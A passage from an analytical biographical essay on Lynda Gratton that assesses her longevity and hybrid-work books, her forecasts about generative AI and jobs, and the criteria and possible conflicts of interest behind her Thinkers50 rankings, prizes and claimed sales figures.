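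The people who most need to change jobs are often the least able to. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations may have to move to new ones within a decade. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. Only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

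Poor health limits people even more. In England in 2018–20, people in the poorest tenth of areas could expect to be in good health until about 52, compared with about 70 in the richest tenth. Many were unwell long before the pension age of 66, let alone 80. The book predicts that most of the added years will be healthy, but acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. It cites a comparison of 12 rich countries in which severe disability among older people had fallen in five and risen in three.

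Gratton and Scott's website for *The 100-Year Life* acknowledges that the poorest do not have a 100-year life expectancy, and that a long life could be a curse for people without money or education. They responded more fully to such concerns in *The New Long Life* (2020), which moved much of the responsibility from individuals to institutions. The book also addresses how people can work for longer if robots take their jobs, a question posed in Welcome to the Jungle's *The New Long Life* (2021). Gratton and Scott ask governments to support workers through changes of job, colleges to teach adults of all ages, and employers to stop treating age as a guide to what someone can do. In an extract, *How Employers Need to Change for Employees' Longer Lives*, they called it "imperative" for corporate practice to catch up with 60-year careers.

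The reply is right about who has to act, but it turns a forecast into a plan for action. Low-paid workers will be able to lead multi-stage lives only if somebody pays for it. There are small examples of what that could look like. Andy Briggs, a pensions executive, described one in London Business School's *How to thrive in work as we live longer*, a summary of a 2026 discussion with Gratton. Jaguar Land Rover retrained people who stitched leather seats by hand, and many became trainers of the next generation as arthritis slowed them down. BT moved some of its ageing engineers to solving customers' problems by video call.

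### Life Shift in Japan

The book had its greatest public influence in Japan, where the publisher called it *Life Shift*. In September 2017 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe set up a Council for Designing the 100-Year Life Society and appointed Gratton to it. She told Thinkers50 that the book also became a manga, with her and Scott as characters, and later a textbook for 14-year-olds in many Japanese schools.

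The council completed its main recommendations in June 2018. It called for free preschool for all children aged three to five, free or subsidised higher education for students from poor families, and better pay for care workers. It also wanted more retraining for adults, changes to universities and more jobs for people over 65. The government made preschool free in October 2019. Since April 2021 employers have been asked by law to try to offer their staff work until age 70.

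It is hard to say how much of this came from Gratton. Abe called an election two weeks after the council's first meeting and campaigned on free preschool, so the most expensive recommendation was already his policy. The ageing population had also been a worry in Japan for decades. The sections on adult retraining and later careers are closest to the book. At the least, the book gave the government a hopeful name for a subject that people usually discussed as a burden.

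### *Redesigning Work*

The pandemic led Gratton to write again about how work is organised. In May 2021 the *Harvard Business Review* put her article "How to Do Hybrid Right" on its cover, and Penguin asked her for a book on hybrid work, in which people divide the week between their employer's premises and home or another place. She told Thinkers50 that writing it "ruined at least a year of my life", although she had plenty of material from the diary she had kept throughout the pandemic and from HSM Advisory's work advising companies on the subject.

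*Redesigning Work* (2022) starts from the idea that the pandemic had "unfrozen" habits that employers had taken for granted, and that these would soon become fixed again. The book describes a four-step process in which managers find out what each job needs to go well, imagine other ways of arranging it, test the ideas on a small scale, and make the successful ones permanent.

Suppose a team of designers complains that it spends its office days on video calls. Its manager first works out that drafting needs quiet and that design reviews go better face to face. She considers several timetables and tries one with two shared office days without calls. After a couple of months, she compares the team's missed deadlines and errors with those of a similar team, then decides whether to keep the timetable. A company that starts by ordering everyone into the office three days a week skips the first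 three steps.

BlueSky Thinking's *The Influencers* lists some of the book's cases. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu designed three types of office for different kinds of work, and Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, created roles to coordinate remote and office staff. These cases show what companies tried, but a randomised trial provides better evidence on hybrid work itself. Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang reported in 2024 that, among 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, working from home two days a week cut resignations by a third and had no measurable effect on performance reviews or promotions. The trial supports Gratton's view that hybrid work can succeed, but Trip.com applied one rule to everyone in the hybrid group, so it is still unclear whether her four steps work better than a sensible rule.

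In London Business School's *4 ways the workplace will change in 2026*, Gratton forecast that hybrid work would stabilise that year as teams agreed clear expectations. In the United States, the share of working days spent at home had already been fairly steady since 2023.

### The eight threads and the "pivotal 40s"

Gratton wrote *Living the 100-Year Life*, published in September 2026, without Scott. It is a practical guide for individuals that follows four fictional characters at different stages of life. She told London Business School that she now thinks people facing a long life need better judgement. She had once assumed they needed better plans, but she now thinks plans assume too much predictability.

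The book compares a working life to a fabric woven from eight threads. Four concern productivity:

- mastery, or deepening a skill
- knowing, or understanding oneself, other people and the world
- cooperation
- amplifying, or using AI and other technology to extend what one can do

The other four threads, friendship, intimacy, calm and adventure, sustain a person. Readers take a free online test, notice which threads they have neglected and choose some to strengthen. For each thread, Gratton suggests three actions and three promises to one's future self. The threads resemble the intangible assets of 2016, but they are divided more finely and include technology. She does not ask for a perfect balance, and says there is no formula for how much time each thread deserves. That is sensible, but it leaves readers to make the hardest decision, which is what to give up.

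That July, Gratton (2026) addressed employers in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research: As Careers Get Longer, Midcareer Work Needs to Change*. She argued that people in their twenties can experiment and people in their sixties often find new options, but those in the "pivotal 40s" have the heaviest responsibilities and the least time to think. They also score lowest on calm in her diagnostic tests. She had run a ten-week pilot for 20 mid-level and senior professionals from three companies, with weekly exercises and discussions among colleagues. Participants told her that time to reflect was rare and surprisingly useful, and that they worried more about whether they were in the right place than about performing better.

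Gratton recommends that employers schedule time for reflection, design jobs that stretch people, allow side projects and temporary postings, and make sideways moves normal. All of this would cost employers little to try. But the pilot had no comparison group, and results from 20 professionals at large companies cannot show that a whole generation is suffering. One remedy she suggests is a group programme like the one she had just run. Her main finding, that midlife is when change is "most necessary but least likely to happen", is also close to what Webb said in 2016. She now wants employers to make room for small changes within a career, which is more realistic than expecting people to leave for two years.

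She may soon have the means for larger studies. Around October 2025, London Business School announced a £25 million gift from an anonymous alumnus for its first endowed research institute, now called the SARI Foundation Institute for Work, Careers and Longevity. The School lists Gratton as the institute's academic director, though the University of Chicago Graham School called her co-director when advertising a talk by her. London Business School's fundraising pages link the gift to her work and that of Herminia Ibarra, a colleague who studies career change. Because the endowment's income doesn't depend on the findings, the institute is freer than the consortium to report that a popular policy has failed.

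### Generative AI

*The 100-Year Life* repeated an estimate that technology threatened 47% of American jobs. According to Callihan's summary, the book predicted that people would keep an advantage in complex problem-solving and in dealing with one another. Their advantage in complex problem-solving has since shrunk a good deal.

By 2024 Gratton was more cautious about forecasts, having trusted technologists too much in *The Shift*. She told Thinkers50 that technology companies, and consultancies such as BCG and McKinsey that sell generative AI, said it would transform everything, while labour economists could not see this in the employment figures. She expected it to change work and thought it could be good for people, as she believed every earlier technology had been.

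Gratton forecast that in 2026 AI would "augment, not substitute" human activity, that teams would agree when and how to use it, and that managers would ask which human abilities, such as judgement and empathy, they needed to protect. She was still giving similar advice in August, when the Squiggly Careers podcast episode *The 100 year life with Lynda Gratton* (2026) covered how to use AI to amplify human strengths. Like many of the predictions in *The Shift*, the forecast included no measure of success, so almost any outcome short of mass unemployment could count as fulfilling it.

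The evidence so far is mixed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, supports Gratton's view when it comes to whole occupations. AI now does parts of a radiologist's job, yet demand for radiologists is higher than it was ten years ago. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have become far more capable, and businesses often use AI to replace human effort. In October 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported that 77% of the tasks companies gave Anthropic's Claude through their own software were for automation. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that it is too early to claim such harm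 to particular groups. Gratton mentioned a "frozen jobs market for recent graduates" in her forecast but did not consider that AI might be part of the cause. A company can use AI to help its experienced staff and hire fewer beginners as a result.

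## Rankings, prizes and book sales

Gratton's forecasts have a mixed record, but managers have rated her highly for more than twenty years. Her biographies most often mention her place in the Thinkers50 ranking. British business writers Stuart Crainer and Des Dearlove started the ranking in 2001 to find the most influential living management thinker.

### How Thinkers50 compiles its ranking

In odd-numbered years, anyone can nominate a thinker on the Thinkers50 website. The company also asks publishers, business school staff and people it has honoured before for nominations. Crainer and Dearlove then lead the judging, with advice from a panel. They use ten criteria and consider both the long term and the previous two years.

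Four of the ten criteria concern what Thinkers50 calls viability: the rigour of the research and the ideas' relevance, durability, and reach across countries and industries. The other six concern visibility: citations, media coverage, public speaking, communication skills, links with well-known institutions, and practical tools. Thinkers50 does not publish the weights. If all the criteria counted equally, visibility would make up 60% of the score and rigour 10%. In its guide for 2021, Thinkers50 included speaking fees under public speaking, but its current ranking page lists "popularity" instead.

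The ranking method has changed a good deal. For the first ranking, the organisers combined an email survey of just over 400 people with the views of an expert panel, according to Onrec's *Old economy wisdom has most influence on global business* (2001). The ten criteria then included loyalty of followers and a "guru factor", which Amble (2009), in *The most influential business gurus*, explained as whether the thinker was "guru material by your definition and expectation".

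Public voting grew over the next few rankings. The Times worked with the founders on the 2009 list, and more than 3,000 people voted, including readers of the newspaper's website. The judges then assessed the top 100. Herminia Ibarra's *The 15 Most Influential Thinkers in Business* describes how, by 2013, the organisers were dividing the criteria between recent and long-term influence. The public now nominates candidates instead of voting for them. After 2015, Thinkers50 stopped naming the panel that advises its founders, to protect the members from lobbying.

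### Gratton's places

| Year | Place | Her latest book at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 41st | *Living Strategy* |
| 2005 | 34th | *The Democratic Enterprise* |
| 2007 | 19th | *Hot Spots* |
| 2009 | 18th | *Glow* |
| 2011 | 12th | *The Shift* |
| 2013 | 14th | *The Shift* |
| 2015 | 31st | *The Key* |
| 2017 | 29th | *The 100-Year Life* |
| 2019 | 13th | *The 100-Year Life* |
| 2021 | Listed, outside the top ten | *The New Long Life* |
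| 2023 | Listed, outside the top ten | *Redesigning Work* |
| 2025 | Not listed | *Redesigning Work* |

When Thinkers50 announced Gratton's Lifetime Achievement Award, Dearlove called her "a fixture" in the ranking since 2011, but she had also been in the four previous lists. *The Thinkers Top 50* (Amble, 2003) reported her 41st place, and *Who is the world's most influential business thinker alive today?* (Dixon, 2005) reproduced the article from The Times that put her 34th. Speakers Corner (2009), a speakers' bureau, gave the 2007 list, and domain-b's *Ratan Tata among top 50 global thinkers of 2009* (2009) gave the 2009 list. The blogger profmsr (2011) copied the 2011 list from a Thinkers50 email, which gave her previous place as 18th. Thinkers50 may count from 2011 because it introduced its awards that year.

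Her Thinkers50 profile also lists her as "Ranked in 2025", but she is not among that year's 50 entries. Thinkers50 inducted her into its Hall of Fame in 2024, and its rules exclude members from later rankings. London Business School's *LBS Professors feted in 2025 Thinkers50 Ranking* (2025) congratulates only Herminia Ibarra and Michael Jacobides. Whoever updated the profile probably confused the 2025 ranking with the award she received that year.

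Her ranking has only loosely followed the publication of her books. She rose fifteen places in the year of *Hot Spots*, which The Times called "a breakthrough moment" for her in an article that the blogger frank (2009) copied in *現今最有影響力的五十位管理大師*. But she was only 29th in the first ranking after *The 100-Year Life*, and did not reach 13th until two years later. Small movements mean little because the voters, judges and criteria changed over the years.

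Gratton appeared in eleven rankings in a row, from 2003 to 2023. By comparison, only 19 of the 50 people in the first ranking were still there in 2009.

The founders choose the members of the Hall of Fame in consultation with the panel, and Thinkers50 describes membership as its most prestigious recognition. Those who joined with Gratton included the creativity researcher Teresa Amabile and, posthumously, the Japanese industrialist Shibusawa Eiichi. The Lifetime Achievement Award is for long-term influence on how people think about and practise management. Gratton received it at London's Guildhall in November 2025, fourteen years after she presented the first one to the management writer Charles Handy.

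### Visibility and the truth of ideas

One objection is that such a ranking measures how well known a thinker is, which may have little to do with whether the ideas are true. The early lists provide much evidence for this. In 2007 Gratton was one place above Donald Trump, then a property developer and television host, and two above Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist. Patrick Dixon, a futurist who rose from 46th to 17th in 2005, wondered whether the nine million visitors to his website had helped, and noted that the judges' final adjustments would be partly subjective.

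Specialists' choices can differ considerably from the Thinkers50. In 2003 Laurence Prusak and Thomas Davenport asked about 200 business gurus who had influenced them most, and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to IFSQN's *From the Harvard Business Review*, the social scientist James March came second, behind Peter Drucker. March was not in the Thinkers50 lists of 2005, 2007 or 2009, although he lived until 2018 and his work on how organisations make decisions is still widely cited.

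Thinkers50 replies that its lists are "not simple popularity contests". The panel can correct the public's choices, rigour is one of the criteria, and the judges look for clear evidence that people have used an idea. Crainer told Myatt, in *The World's Top 50 Leadership and Management Thinkers*, that the ranking is "open and independent". Thinkers50's examples of impact include four million sales of *Blue Ocean Strategy*, a book about finding new markets, and five million downloads of the Business Model Canvas, a planning chart. These figures show that many people wanted the ideas, but a company can adopt an idea and gain nothing from it. The 2009 criteria did include whether companies had put a thinker's ideas into practice successfully, but a panel could hardly have checked that for 100 people.

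Independence is also hard to achieve because people who know management writing well enough to judge it often know the writers too. The advisers in 2011 included executives from Harvard Business Review Group, Financial Times Prentice Hall and McGraw Hill (University of Toronto, 2011). The first two had already published Gratton's work, and McGraw Hill published *The Key* three years later. Crainer had edited London Business School's magazine, and in 2009 he and Dearlove were associates of a research lab there. Thinkers50 requires panel members for its awards to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from the category concerned, but it describes no such rule for the ranking. None of this shows that anyone favoured Gratton.

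The best defence of the ranking is that it measures influence rather than whether a thinker is right. Dearlove said as much at the start, when he called it a benchmark of "who's in and who's out" in a multi-million dollar industry. Two years later he said the results showed how fickle managers were. On that reading, Gratton's places are good evidence that she has had the attention of managers and publishers for two decades, but they do not show whether a multi-stage life is practical for most people or whether the *Hot Spots* formula works.

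Gratton said in London Business School's *LBS faculty appear in Thinkers50 2021* (2021) that connecting research with corporate practice was crucial at the School and that she was pleased to see this work acknowledged in the ranking.

### Prizes from editors, personnel managers, book judges and the School

Three of her prizes are for individual pieces of writing. Her article with Ghoshal on integrating companies won the MIT Sloan Management Review's Richard Beckhard Prize in 2003, and the BP teaching case won a best strategy case award from the European Case Clearing House in 2005. "Managers Can't Do It All", which she wrote with Diane Gherson, a former head of personnel at IBM, won the *Harvard Business Review*'s Warren Bennis Prize. The School dates this prize to 2022 on her profile and to 2023 in *LBS professors named as leading thinkers* (2023). The article appeared in 2022, so the profile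 probably gives the year of publication instead of the year of the prize.

The article and case prizes are her most specific honours because they were awarded for particular texts. The article prizes suggest that she writes clearly and usefully for managers, and the case prize suggests that teachers found the BP case useful. These prizes are not a substitute for testing by other researchers. The 1987 paper on assessment centres and the 1997 paper on soft and hard HRM have been tested more, or rest on closer observation, than the prize-winning work, but none of the honours on the School's list is for either paper.

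Human resources bodies have honoured her career as a whole. She received the Tata HR Leadership Award in India in 2010, and that November the National Academy of Human Resources in the United States elected her a fellow. The Center for Creative Leadership, an American training and research organisation, gave her its Walter F. Ulmer Jr Award for applied research in 2011. She has also won an Australian HR prize, and the British trade publication HR Magazine gave her a lifetime achievement award in 2013.

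These awards show her standing in several countries within the profession she writes for. They also come from the world where she finds her clients. The Indian award, for example, bears the name of Tata, whose technology company was a founding member of her consortium. The Ulmer award is the most closely connected with research, though it is also given for work that practitioners can use.

Her books have done especially well with prize judges in Japan. *The Shift* won a Japanese business book of the year award, which the School dates to 2012 on her profile and to 2013 in its account of her research. The later date is right, because the translation came out in the summer of 2012 and won the 2013 award the following spring. According to its website, *The 100-Year Life* came second to Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* in the same competition in 2017. *The 100-Year Life* also won the overall prize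 in a contest that readers decide.

Britain's Chartered Management Institute named *The Key* its Management Book of the Year in 2015. *The 100-Year Life* was shortlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey award in 2016, though London Business School's profile gives the year as 2017. BookBrunch's *FT business book shortlist announced* (2016) lists prizes of £30,000 for the winner and £10,000 for each runner-up. Gratton has also judged that award. *Redesigning Work* later won an Axiom medal in the United States, according to London Business School's *Redesigning Work picks up a US publishing medal*. Such awards are evidence that a book is readable and timely, but the judges of *The Shift* could not know whether its forecasts for 2025 would prove accurate.

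London Business School gave Gratton its Excellence in Teaching award in 2016. Some biographies call it "teacher of the year" or date it to 2015. The award is better evidence of how well she teaches than any ranking, and it fits the long demand for her executive programme, but it has no bearing on whether her theories are correct.

### The Times, the Financial Times and a million copies

According to the School's account of her research, The Times ranked Gratton among the top 15 business thinkers in 2011. This almost certainly refers to her 12th place in that year's Thinkers50, and the School now credits Thinkers50 with the top 15 place. The Times had published earlier rankings, and biographers had already credited it with placing her in the top 20. ExpertFile's profile dates the top 20 place to 2007, when Thinkers50 ranked her 19th, and HR Magazine's *Lynda Gratton, professor of management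 practice, London Business School* dates it to 2009, when she was 18th. By 2011 the *Harvard Business Review* was sponsoring the ranking, according to Porchlight Books' *The Thinkers50* (2011).

Another common claim may have become exaggerated through repetition. According to Poets & Quants' *World's Best B-School Professors Lynda Gratton* (2012), the Financial Times chose Gratton in 2008 as the thinker most likely to make a meaningful difference over the next decade. HR Magazine refers to "gurus" in the plural, which suggests that the newspaper chose several people.

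The safer reading of the sales figures is that all Gratton's books together have sold more than a million copies. In 2026 London Business School credited *The 100-Year Life* alone with more than a million, but Thinkers50 gave that figure for her ten books together in September 2025, and a later biography from the University of Chicago Graham School gives it for eleven. Both claims could be true, since "over a million" sets no upper limit. However, a publicist who knew that one book had sold a million would probably say so, and the London Business School article also misdates the book to 2020.

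*The 100-Year Life* probably accounts for a large share of them. The publisher of its Japanese edition, Gratton and Scott's *LIFE SHIFT* (2016), reported more than 260,000 copies by March 2018, less than a year and a half after publication. *The Shift* had earlier sold over 34,000 copies in Japan in under two months, already more than in any other country, Gratton said in London Business School's *The Shift becomes best seller in Japan*. She thought readers were grateful to learn that they had a choice about how to work.

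Sources also differ on how many languages her books have appeared in. Thinkers50 gives more than 20, while Penguin and the Graham School give more than 15. HR Magazine gave the higher figure in a biography written when *The Shift* was her latest book, so new translations alone do not explain the difference.

The School listed the sales and translations of *Hot Spots* and *The Shift* under "Evidence of quality" when it described her research to the government's assessors. They are better evidence of reach than of quality, because sales show that people bought a book but not how many finished it, followed its advice or benefited from doing so.
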